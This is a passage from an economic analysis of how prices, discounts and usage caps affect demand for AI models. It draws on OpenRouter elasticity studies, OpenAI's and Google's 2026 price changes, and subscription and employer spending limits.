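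The average price can change even when no model's price does. Suppose a provider's value group contains one model at $1 and another at $3, and equal use makes the average $2. If customers shift until 80% of their tokens go to the cheaper model, the average falls to $1.40, which looks like a 30% price cut but results from customers switching models. Lisk tried to correct for this with statistical instruments, which predict a product's price from the number and quality of competing models. The correction works only if those factors affect demand only through price.

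Lisk then estimated a nested logit, a standard model of how customers choose between products, with open and closed AI models in separate groups. It allows customers to switch more readily within a group than between groups. The average own-price elasticity was −0.78.

That number depends on an assumption about how much AI use takes place outside the OpenRouter products in the study. Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice as large as the use observed there. The results change considerably with other assumptions:

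| Assumed market size, relative to observed use | Own-price elasticity |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | −1.10 |
| 2 times | −0.78 |
| 2.5 times | −1.21 |
| 3 times | The model breaks down |

When total AI use is assumed to be three times the observed use, the model implies that a higher price increases demand. The real market is much larger than that. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Azure's model service handled 100 trillion in a single quarter. Because the model fails well before the assumed total is realistic, the estimate of −0.78 is at best a rough guide.

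Lisk had more confidence in the result about substitution. When the price of one of the larger products rises 10%, another product in the same group gains about 1.3% on average, while one in the other group gains less than 0.1%. Substitution is about 15 times stronger within a group than between groups, with a 95% range of 10 to 49. This ratio is about the same when the assumed market size is 1.5 times observed use instead of twice.

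If this is right, a closed provider that raises its price alone would lose customers mostly to other closed providers. If all the closed providers raised prices together, they would lose fewer customers, because their customers seem reluctant to move to open models. However, Lisk tested only one way of dividing the market. Closed models also tend to be more expensive and are often more capable, so customers may be choosing by price or quality rather than by whether a model is open or closed.

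The evidence from new releases is less consistent. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival models changed little. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, no major rival lost much use and total use seemed to grow. This is one of the few hints in the records that cheap AI creates new use as well as shifting existing use between models. The evidence is weak, because OpenRouter was growing quickly anyway and a large new customer could have arrived at the same time.

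### Comparing versions by capability and price

Zhang and colleagues had the longest record, with weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026. Their demand estimates use the part up to May 2026, which covers 261 model versions. They accounted for quality directly by combining benchmark results into a single measure of capability. Their main equation, in simplified form, is

log(version's share ÷ outside share) = θ × capability − λ × log(price) + effects of other features, the developer and the week

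The outside share is the part of OpenRouter's tokens that goes to free services, models without matching benchmark data and many small models. The coefficient θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability, and λ measures how strongly they respond to price.

Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74. If two versions have the same price and other features, customers are therefore about 15 times as likely to choose the one that is one standard deviation more capable. They estimate λ at 0.69, with a standard error of 0.19. The own-price elasticity is −λ × (1 − the version's share), or about −0.7 for a typical version.

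They hoped to get closer to a real price experiment by using an event in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its competitors' prices. This made other models relatively expensive for reasons unrelated to their own quality. But when they applied the same method to 26 different eight-week periods, they got similar answers whether or not anything unusual had happened. So the method was just comparing expensive versions with cheap ones, and if the expensive versions have advantages that benchmarks miss, the estimate of 0.69 is too low.

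An elasticity of −0.7 is also strange from the seller's point of view. A provider that raised its price by 10% would lose only about 6% of its sales, so its revenue would rise and its computing costs would fall. A profit-maximising provider should keep raising its price until customers become more sensitive to price.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also inferred λ from profit margins. A typical developer of open-weight models charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest host of the same model, which suggests a margin of about 73%. For that margin to maximise profit, λ would have to be about 1.4 if the developer prices each version on its own, or about 1.9 if it considers the effect on its other versions. Their estimate from changes in closed models' list prices is lower than both, at 0.87, with a 95% range of 0.36 to 1.49. Few such changes were available, and the models' shares were already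 moving before them.

Lisk suggests a different explanation for the low elasticity. Providers may be charging less than the most profitable price to attract customers while the market is young. If so, estimates based on profit margins are too high, because they assume that providers already charge the most profitable price. Both explanations could be partly right, and a range of 0.7 to about 2 for λ is a fair summary of the evidence.

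Even an exact value of λ would not give the market elasticity, because the equation divides a fixed market between products and does not allow for developers who stop using AI. With an outside share of 19%, the most recent figure in the paper, the equation implies that a 10% rise in the price of every paid version would reduce their combined use by about 1.3%. The lost use would move to free services and smaller models on OpenRouter.

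The estimate also cannot separate the number of users from use per user. Zhang and colleagues tested whether customers use fewer tokens per request when prices are higher, but the estimated effect was negative with some methods and positive with another. Among coding agents, tokens per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while capability was getting cheaper. Better agents can also take on longer jobs, so the lower price may have contributed little to the increase.

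The records show more clearly how long customers take to respond. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only 12% of the eventual response comes in the week of a change, about half within five and a half weeks, and about two thirds within two months. Switching takes time because developers have to test the new version and adapt their software to it.

### How quickly a price rise wears off

Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI falls by 71% a year. Almost all of this comes from new versions that offer more capability for the same money, because existing versions rarely get cheaper. The time this takes to cancel a price rise is

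months = 12 × ln(new price ÷ old price) ÷ −ln(1 − 0.71)

For a doubled price, this gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.238, or 6.7 months. If every provider doubled its prices today and kept later prices at twice what they would otherwise have been, customers could buy today's capability at today's price in about seven months. This would take less than two months with a 20% rise and just under two years with a tenfold rise.

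Permanently doubling prices is therefore more like a seven-month delay than a lasting barrier, though customers would stay seven months behind where they would have been. To stop capability from becoming cheaper at all, providers would have to multiply their prices by 3.4 every year. If they doubled only the prices of existing versions and launched new ones at normal prices, customers could escape the increase by switching.

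The effect of a flat tax on tokens would last longer. Suppose a government adds a tax of $10 per million tokens to a model that costs $10 per million. After seven months, a model of the same capability might cost $5 before tax and $15 with tax. The total would never fall below $10 per million tokens, however cheap AI became, though providers could lower the cost of a task by finding ways to do it with fewer tokens.

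The seven-month figure is an average, and customers who always choose the cheapest suitable model would recover faster. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for GPT-4-level capability fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. At that rate, a doubled price would return to its original level in about two and a half months. The seven-month figure also assumes a fixed level of capability, but many customers used much of the improvement to buy better models, so the average price paid per token fell by only 17% a year. A customer who always buys the strongest model would continue to pay double.

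Individual versions lose importance even faster. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical frontier version, one in the top tenth for capability at release, loses half of its revenue share within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rivals take about four fifths of the lost share. Its dollar revenue on OpenRouter barely changes over the year because the marketplace grows about twelvefold. A price rise or usage limit on one named version would soon cover only a small part of the market, so a lasting policy would have to include new versions as they come out.

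### What each estimate measures and who is missing

| Study | What it compares | Elasticity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Cheap and expensive models | About −0.06 | Does not account for quality |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open-weight model | −1.11 | Measures switching between hosts, so it is only a short-run ceiling for the market |
| Lisk | Groups of one provider's models | −0.78 | Depends on the assumed size of the market |
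| Zhang and colleagues | Model versions of known capability | About −0.7, or up to about −2 with other methods | Has no real price experiment and no option to stop using AI |

All of these estimates come from OpenRouter, whose customers are not typical. About half of its recent use is for programming, and many of its customers are start-ups and app developers. They have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare prices and switch models.

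Marketplace records mostly leave out large companies that buy directly from a provider or through a cloud service. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and expect companies with large contracts to switch more slowly. If they are right, a price rise for one model would reduce these companies' use of it less than the estimates suggest, at least until their contracts come up for renewal.

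Consumer apps such as ChatGPT are missing from the records too. Their subscribers do not pay by the token, so these elasticities cannot be used to predict what would happen if the monthly fee doubled. The records also leave out models that people run on their own computers, which some customers might switch to if prices rose sharply.

Perhaps the most important gap in OpenRouter's records is people who do not use AI at all. A small business that rejects an AI tool as too expensive never appears in them. Price may have a large effect on how many organisations adopt AI, and token counts from existing customers would not reveal it.

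## Price changes observed as they happened

The marketplace records described so far contain few large price changes. OpenAI made one from 27 July to 14 August 2026, when it cut prices on OpenRouter by at least half for GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-range model, and GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna 13.8-fold. Pacing adoption would require price rises, which are rarer, and the two most recent ones provide much less evidence about demand.

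### OpenAI's discounts on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use in the 19 days before the discounts, the 19 days of the programme and the six days after it. The discount on OpenRouter was 50% throughout. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices everywhere, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). From then on, the combined reduction was 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna.

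| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens before 27 July | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| 27 to 29 July | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| 30 July to 14 August | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| From 15 August | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Daily use during the programme, compared with before | 5.6 times | 13.8 times |

Ignoring the minus sign, the elasticity is

elasticity = ln(new use ÷ old use) ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

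For Terra this is ln 5.6 ÷ ln 2.5, or about 1.9, and for Luna ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10, or about 1.1. Both are above 1, so customers spent more on each model when it was cheaper. At the full discounts, they spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra and 1.4 times as much on Luna.

These elasticities are rough. Luna's is probably a little low, because its discount was only 50% for the first three days. Averaging the discount over all 19 days raises Luna's to about 1.3 and Terra's to about 2.0.

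Other problems inflate the figures. OpenAI released these models on 9 July, whereas price cuts often come months after a model's launch, according to Axios. The "before" period therefore begins a day before their release and covers weeks when many developers were still testing them. Use would probably have grown without a discount. Sol, the strongest model in the family, came out on the same day and stayed at full price, and its use rose only 11%, from 71.2 billion tokens a day to 79.1 billion. If Terra and Luna would also have grown by 11% without the discount, the simple elasticities fall only slightly, to 1.8 and 1.1. Sol is an imperfect comparison because some of its customers may have moved to the discounted models, and developers may take longer to hand routine work to a new small model than to try a new flagship.

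Sol's own 50% discount on OpenRouter, which began on 17 August, is better evidence that price was responsible. Sol's use jumped immediately, and the model was by then more than five weeks old, so a launch surge is an unlikely explanation. Sol never went back to its original price. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) records that OpenAI cut the list price on 21 August, by 20% for input and a third for output.

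Even if the discounts caused nearly all of the increase, some of it may not have been new use of AI. The 50% discount applied to purchases through OpenRouter, so a developer who already used Luna through OpenAI's API could halve the bill by switching to OpenRouter. OpenRouter would record a new customer, while total use of Luna stayed the same. The offer was also temporary, which gave customers a reason to bring forward work that could wait, such as sorting a large archive of documents. A permanent cut would not cause that rush, but it might have a larger effect in the long run as people built products that depended on the lower price.

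### Shares and token counts

Terra and Luna's share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Competitors' share fell by 5.3 percentage points and the share of OpenAI's other models by 1.9 points, so about three quarters of the gain in share came from outside OpenAI. A company can lose share while its use grows, so these figures don't show how much use moved from competitors to OpenAI, which would be the reverse of leakage.

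OpenAI's whole family rose from 7.1% of tokens to 12.4%, which means competitors fell from 92.9% to 87.6%. Their token count would still have risen if total volume grew by more than

92.9 ÷ 87.6 − 1 = 6%

OpenRouter's total volume grew by about a fifth, from about 8.4 trillion tokens a day before the programme to 10.1 trillion during it. These totals come from dividing Google's daily tokens by Google's share of the total, both given in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a dashboard that estimates providers' sales on OpenRouter. At those volumes, use of competitors' models rose by about 13%. This agrees with OpenRouter's own account, which reports that token counts rose for most other developers, but not for Anthropic.

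The same estimates don't establish whether the discounts made the whole market bigger. Use of models other than Terra and Luna on OpenRouter grew by about 11%. If it would have grown by 11% without the discounts, all the extra use of Terra and Luna was new to OpenRouter, but if it would have grown by 20%, all the extra use came from other models. Either growth rate is plausible, because total volume had already risen by about a quarter between the week starting 8 July and the week starting 20 July, before the discounts began.

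The episode gives a reasonable idea of how strongly customers respond when one company cuts the price of one model for a few weeks, but it provides almost no evidence about the market elasticity, which a general slowdown in adoption would depend on.

### What happened when the discount ended

OpenAI's list price cuts stayed in place after 14 August, but the 50% discount ended, so the prices of Terra and Luna doubled overnight. Their combined daily use was nevertheless 38% higher than during the programme. If customers had responded to the increase as strongly as they did to the cut, use of Terra would have fallen by about 73% and use of Luna by a little over half.

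Most customers left. Of the more than 100,000 who used Terra or Luna during the programme, about 32% used either of them in the following six days, and 18% matched or exceeded their earlier pace. If no new customers arrived, those who stayed must have used, on average, more than four times as much as the average customer had during the programme (1.38 ÷ 0.32 = 4.3). In a post about the study, OpenRouter said the higher volume was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers.

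The retention figure could be too low or too high. Someone who uses Luna once a fortnight could easily miss a six-day window and would look like a lost customer. But OpenRouter excluded accounts it classed as churned, which probably makes retention look better than it was.

The 38% increase is even less reliable because it compares the six days with the average for the whole programme. Use may have been climbing throughout, so the total could have dropped from its level on 14 August and still exceeded that average. A few large customers can also change these numbers a lot. On one of the two channels that sell Google's models through OpenRouter, Vantage's estimate of daily use rose from 584 billion tokens on 4 August to 1.15 trillion the next day, then fell to 430 billion by 8 August.

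Still, the contrast between the number of users and the use per user is hard to dismiss. A price rise that drives away two thirds of customers while total use goes up would not reduce the amount of work AI does. It would give displaced workers almost no extra time to adjust, since the heaviest users probably include the firms automating the most.

### Whether this was the Jevons paradox

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find so many new uses for cheap steam power. This became known as the Jevons paradox. It concerns consumption of the underlying resource, which for AI is computing, rather than the ordinary tendency of people to buy more of something when its price falls.

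OpenRouter's title refers to the paradox, but its data cannot show that the paradox occurred. The 50% discount lowered the price of tokens without reducing the computing needed to produce them. OpenAI's list price cuts did reflect better efficiency. If the computing needed for each Luna token fell by 80%, in line with the price, producing 13.8 times as many tokens would take about 2.8 times as much computing. But a developer who moves a job from a large model to Luna probably reduces the computing that job needs. Depending on how many developers did so, total computing could have risen or fallen while Luna's token count grew.

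Longer records show spending rising as prices fall, which is closer to what Jevons described. *Jevons or Bust*, an article from Andreessen Horowitz, covers most of 2025. The price per token on OpenRouter fell to about a third of its February level while use rose fivefold, so spending rose by roughly two thirds. The firm invests in AI and would like the paradox to hold, but the article concedes that it is hard to tell whether price had been limiting demand.

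The changes in 2026 were larger. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. Between those weeks, the average price per token fell by 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold. Over the same period, models improved, agents took on longer jobs and new customers joined, all of which would have increased spending even at constant prices. The average price also falls whenever customers move to cheaper models, the same difficulty that Lisk faced with grouped products.

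EconoTimes also gives an elasticity measure, which fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. Customers are unlikely to have become that much less sensitive to price in six months, so the measure must reflect a lot besides price. In the most recent four-week comparison, token use rose 39% while spending stayed about the same. If that continues, cheaper tokens will increase use but not revenue, and the case for a Jevons effect in spending will be weaker than it looked in the spring.

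### A new version at twice the price

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the price of GPT-5.4. In *GPT-5.5 Price Increase*, Summerville (2026) followed OpenRouter customers whose most-used model was GPT-5.4 before the release and GPT-5.5 after it. Their cost per million tokens rose by 49% to 92%, depending on prompt length.

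Summerville's explanation for why the increase was below 100%, that GPT-5.5 gave shorter answers to long prompts, can't be complete. For prompts of 50,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median answer shrank from 188 tokens to 136. At the old price, 188 tokens of output cost about 0.3 cents, in a request that cost at least 3.7 cents. A 28% shorter answer therefore saves about 2% of the bill, yet the cost in this range rose by only 49%. Averages may have changed more than medians, because a few requests produce very long answers. Customers may also have sent more repeated text, which OpenAI bills at a lower rate.

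The bigger problem for pacing is that the study covers only customers who accepted the new price. It leaves out those who stayed with GPT-5.4, moved to a competitor or gave up. It also reports what customers paid per token but not how much they used. Readers therefore can't calculate an elasticity from it.

The product had changed as well. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 often produces better results with fewer tokens and retries, so the cost of a finished job may have risen by less than the cost per token. At most, the study shows that some developers will pay 50% to 90% more per token for a better model within days of its release. Their willingness to pay would make it harder for a company to slow adoption by charging more for new versions.

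High prices can also change which jobs people give to a model. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig, who wrote in August about Fable, Anthropic's top model. According to Breunig, developers began to consider "what work went where" because Fable cost so much and cheaper models were good enough for so much of the code. In his account, developers responded to the high price by moving routine work to cheaper models, so AI still did that work.

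### Google's scheduled price rise

Google's increase is closer to a proper test because the models stayed the same. On 1 December 2026 it doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. For example, the price of a coding request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens rose from 9 cents to 18 cents (Faisal 2026, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*).

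Google had announced the date weeks earlier, when it described the original prices as introductory. The rise was therefore not a reaction to that week's demand, so it avoids one of the main problems with marketplace data. But customers had time to prepare. Some may have left before December, which would make the effect of the rise look too small, and others may have rushed to finish work in November, which would make it look too large.

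Google Cloud did not change the prices of two other Gemini 4 models, including Neon, which costs $3 for input and $15 for output. In November Neon cost 50% more per token than Argon or Carbon, and since 1 December it has cost 25% less. If customers choose between these models on price, some should now be moving to Neon.

Many customers were already using Neon. Vantage's estimates for Google's two channels on OpenRouter add up to about 407 billion tokens for Neon on 27 November, against 255 billion for Argon and Carbon combined. Customers may have preferred Neon. They may also have been avoiding models that were about to become more expensive in December.

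The increase is only a few days old, and the first figures measure spending. On 4 December, Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) put Google at 51.5% of the two companies' combined sales on the marketplace, up more than ten points in a week. It attributes the gain to the growth of the Gemini 4 family, particularly Neon. The price rise could have added to Google's share even if it reduced use, because doubling a model's price increases spending on it unless use falls by at least half.

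Any fall in the use of Argon and Carbon will also be hard to interpret, because competitors were getting cheaper. According to Willison, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new top models in November priced 20% below their predecessors, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as Argon did before the increase. Customers who leave Google this month may be responding to competitors' prices as much as to Google's increase.

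Another test is due on 1 January 2027, when Google plans to double its introductory prices for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

### Whether cuts and rises have equal effects

Almost all the evidence on large price changes comes from cuts, but pacing adoption would require increases. It is risky to assume that increases would have an equal and opposite effect.

TinyFish, a technology vendor, argues in its newsletter that developers don't lightly redesign a working system because the price of running it has changed, so what they build while a model is discounted keeps running at full price. On this view, a temporary discount can permanently increase use. The heavy users who stayed with Terra and Luna after 14 August fit this pattern. So does the call centre in the discussion of Athey and Scott Morton, which had no reason to rehire its staff when its AI became more expensive.

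A price rise may also have a larger effect than a cut, because a customer whose bill doubles will notice, while a developer who has never used the model may not hear about a discount.

The six days after OpenAI's discount are too few to decide between these views. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers respond slowly to price changes, so the effects of Google's increase should be much clearer by February than they are now.

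If TinyFish is right, the timing of a price increase matters more than its size. A provider that wanted to slow adoption would do better to launch at the full price than to raise a low price after customers have built their products. Google launched cheaply and raised the price later, as a company trying to win customers would.

### Subscribers and free offers

In November 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. This is the closest thing to a large consumer experiment. Counting sign-ups would exaggerate the offer's effect on adoption, because many people who accepted could already use the free version of ChatGPT. The end of the free year is a better test of what they will pay, but people who decline to pay can return to the free version, so a fall in subscribers would not mean an equal fall in users.

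Free credit can lead existing users to try things they would not have paid for. In October 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, gave subscribers on plans costing $100 to $500 a month API credit equal to the plan's monthly price. Willison, who subscribes to both, wrote that the credit might lead to some public demos, since his subscriptions now covered their cost. This is only one programmer's plan, but he seems to have held off on the demos until he could run them at no extra cost.

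Token prices can also affect how much subscribers can do under their usage caps. When OpenAI cut the prices of Terra and Luna in July, it left subscription fees and usage caps unchanged but made each task on those models count less toward the cap. If that reduction matched the cut in API prices, a subscriber who used only Luna could do five times as much work under the same cap. OpenAI could also restrict usage by making each task count more toward the cap, without changing the monthly fee or the stated cap.

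## Usage caps, company budgets and what firms say limits them

How a provider counts use can matter as much as the limit it advertises. Most caps affect a small minority of heavy users, so they can reduce the amount of work AI does while hardly changing the number of people who use it.

### How a usage cap works

A provider first chooses a unit to count, such as messages, tokens, or credits that customers spend at a different rate for each model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* uses messages for GPT-6 Pro, the strongest model in ordinary chat. A standard seat includes 15 messages a month, and a premium seat includes 50 a week.

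Messages are a poor unit for measuring the use of AI agents, because one message can start a job that an agent works on by itself for hours. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its agent for other work, ChatGPT Work, share an allowance that has no fixed equivalent in messages. According to OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, a job uses more of the allowance if it involves more text, more reasoning or a faster mode.

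The provider also decides when the allowance refills. The $20 Plus plan has one allowance for five hours and another for a week, and a subscriber must have some of both left to keep working. Each five-hour window starts with the first message sent after the previous one ends. Someone who starts at 9 a.m. and runs out at 10:30 has to wait until 2 p.m.

Stronger models use up the allowance faster. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, 15 to 150 to GPT-6 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. A message to Astra uses about three times as much of the allowance as one to Sol and about 70 times as much as one to Luna. Increasing only the amount that each Astra message uses would slow use of the strongest model without restricting the others. Subscribers can make an allowance last longer by switching to a smaller model, but switching does not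 help once they have used up an allowance shared across models.

Reaching a usage limit often doesn't stop the work. For each Codex request, OpenAI's system uses the customer's included allowance first and then any credits the customer has bought, and it can switch from one to the other in the middle of a request (Cohen, 2026, *Beyond rate limits*). The customer has to stop only when both run out. Cohen, an OpenAI engineer, described the purpose as protecting users' momentum, which is nearly the opposite of pacing adoption.

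Some subscribers can also buy a reset, which refills their allowance immediately, and OpenAI sometimes gives resets away. To make up for delays in launching Astra, it gave eligible subscribers one reset on 3 September 2026 and another on 4 September, both of which they could save for later. It then refilled their allowances automatically on 7 September. A subscriber who used both resets and the automatic refill could have used up to four weekly allowances in about a week.

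### Anthropic's weekly limits and outside tools

In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said some people were running Claude Code, its coding agent, day and night, and that one subscriber on a $200-a-month plan had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth of model usage. Even $20,000 would be 100 times the plan's monthly price.

Anthropic already limited use within each five-hour window, but this does little to restrain an agent that runs continuously. Someone who works eight hours a day, five days a week, can use about ten of these windows a week, while such an agent can use 33. From 28 August, Anthropic added a weekly cap covering all models and another for Opus 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) reports the company's estimate that subscribers would get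 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. Even the lower figure is about a full working week, though people who ran several copies of Claude Code at once would reach the cap sooner.

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their plans to power OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool, and directed them to the API. Anthropic's model prices did not change, but these users, who had paid nothing extra for each additional task, now had to pay the full token rate. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*.

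A provider could use the same method to slow automation specifically, by keeping flat subscriptions for people who type their own requests and charging by the token for agents that work unattended. This would be closer to Beraja and Zorzi's tax on automation than a general price rise. Anthropic's rule did not work this way, because the subscription still covered Claude Code, which is also an agent. Cherny said the company was giving priority to customers who used its own products and API, so the rule depended on whose software a customer used rather than on what the software did.

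### OpenAI's token billing and five-hour limit

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI began charging for Codex credits by the token instead of by the message. The change applied first to Business and new Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*. *How Much Does Codex Cost?* (2026) dates the switch to 23 April for existing Enterprise plans and 2 April for Plus and Pro subscribers, but OpenAI's price list still showed Plus and Pro on the old rates in May.

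Under the old rates, a message to GPT-5.5 from the user's own computer cost about 14 credits on average. Under the new ones, a million input tokens cost 125 credits and a million output tokens cost 750. Ignoring the discount for repeated text, a request with 52,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs

0.052 × 125 + 0.010 × 750 = 14 credits

A request one-tenth that size now costs 1.4 credits, and one ten times that size costs 140. The change made short questions cheaper and long agent jobs more expensive, so it could have raised or lowered total use, depending on how many of each people run.

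OpenAI's five-hour limit had a different purpose. On 12 July 2026 the company temporarily lifted it for Plus, Pro and Business users, leaving only the weekly limit. Mendes reports in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that the company restored it for Plus on 25 August but not for Pro. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, explained that the limit spreads the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company keep the weekly allowance generous, and stops casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance at once.

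One complaint on OpenAI's forum, in *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?* (2026), fits the second reason. A subscriber used up the weekly allowance in a single session and then faced a six-day wait. To meet deadlines, the subscriber alternated between Codex and Claude Code. The cap reduced this person's use of Codex but apparently had much less effect on their overall use of AI.

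A five-hour limit mainly changes when people use AI during the week. It may increase their total use if it lets the provider offer a higher weekly limit. A provider that wanted to slow adoption would have to lower the weekly limit.

More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened some limits, according to oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese list of price and limit changes. On 29 October OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowances on its $100 and $500 plans and cancelled a planned cut to its $200 plan. The next day Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its own $200 plan but kept the weekly limit. New computing capacity could explain both companies' changes, but so could competition for the customers who pay most.

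### Why caps mostly affect heavy users

Anthropic estimated that its 2025 weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and one subscriber's use was worth tens of thousands of dollars. Together, these figures suggest that use is very unequal. They don't show how much of the total cost comes from heavy users, but a hypothetical example shows how large that share could be.

Imagine 1,000 subscribers, of whom 950 each use $50 worth of AI a month and 50 each use $2,000 worth.

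| | Total monthly use | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $147,500 | 1,000 |
| Cap of $500 per person | $72,500 | 1,000 |
| Removing all 950 light users | $100,000 | 50 |

The 50 heavy users account for 68% of total use. A $500 cap halves the total without removing any users, while removing every light user cuts it by only a third. Use may be less unequal among real subscribers, but OpenRouter's records also suggest that a few customers account for much of it. Total use was higher after the discount on Terra and Luna ended than during it, even though about two thirds of the customers had left.

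Caps on heavy users may leave total use unchanged when computing capacity is scarce. If Anthropic has more demand than its servers can handle, restricting one subscriber's overnight agents frees capacity for other people. The number of users could rise while the total amount of work stays the same. This is a realistic possibility, since Cherny described capacity as something Anthropic manages and Sottiaux gave a similar reason for OpenAI's five-hour limit.

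Subscription caps also don't apply to many of the organisations that could automate the most work. Enterprise customers on OpenAI's flexible pricing have no fixed limits and can use as much as they pay for. OpenAI says Codex costs about $100 to $200 per developer per month on average, but this varies widely. At that average, a company with 5,000 developers would pay $500,000 to $1 million a month, and only its own budget would limit its spending.

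### Surcharges on long contexts

When a GPT-6 Astra prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI raises the input price from $10 to $20 per million tokens and the output price from $50 to $75. Both increases apply to the whole request.

A law firm that asks Astra to review a 300,000-token case file and gets a 20,000-token report would pay $7.50, with $6 for input and $1.50 for output. Without the surcharge, the request would cost $4. The firm could instead split the file into two requests and repeat 50,000 tokens of background in both, which would cost $4.50. The surcharge therefore matters most for work that is hard to split, such as finding contradictions between documents at opposite ends of the file.

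These surcharges are becoming less common. Anthropic used to charge up to 100% more for requests above 200,000 tokens but dropped the surcharge for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows*. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens and raises the output price by half. Its newer Gemini 4 Argon costs the same per token at any length, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). OpenAI does not apply its surcharge when Enterprise staff use Codex through their ChatGPT accounts.

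Restricting context may also fail to reduce token use. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* quotes a customer who raised an agent's context limit from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that it used fewer tokens overall. A likely reason is that an agent with little context has to keep summarising its work and rereading files. Anthropic chose this testimonial to promote its product, so it is weak evidence, but a tighter limit could plausibly make agents do worse work and use more tokens.

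### Employers' budgets

Companies that pay by usage have to set their own limits. In June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Uber had spent its annual AI budget in four months.

Uber had encouraged staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked them by how much they used, according to The American Bazaar. Employees can now track their spending on a dashboard and exceed the cap with permission. An engineer who reaches the limit on Claude Code can switch to Cursor, another coding tool, because each tool has a separate budget.

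The cap is 7.5 to 15 times OpenAI's average for Codex. Uber's engineers may be much heavier users than average, but the cap probably still affects a minority of them. Willison (2026) calculated that an engineer using two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Willison took this as a hint of how much the tools are worth to Uber, but it is a rough one because most engineers may spend far less than the cap and some may have permission to spend more.

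Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reported that 95% of Uber's engineers used AI tools and that agents wrote about 10% of its code. These figures describe use before the cap could have had much effect. The cap is unlikely to reduce the number of users much, because light users have no reason to stop. Uber's spending and token records from the following months would show whether use per engineer fell. Spending alone could mislead, since engineers can stay within a budget by giving routine work to cheaper models, as Breunig described developers doing with Fable.

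A cap in dollars also loosens as AI becomes cheaper. Zhang and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted prices fall by 71% a year. At that rate, $1,500 would buy about 3.4 times as much work of the same quality a year later. An employer that wanted to hold AI use steady would have to keep lowering the cap. Uber wanted to control its costs, so it has no reason to do this.

Employers can also slow AI use by no longer encouraging it. In April 2026, Meta took down "Claudenomics", a leaderboard of employees' token use. Its employees had used more than 60 trillion tokens in a month, over half of what OpenRouter handled in all of 2025. The leaderboard rewarded token use whether or not the work was useful, so some of that use may have disappeared with little loss to the company.

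### What firms and workers give as reasons

Uber and Meta are large companies that already use a great deal of AI. In surveys of firms that do not use it, by contrast, cost is not the leading obstacle.

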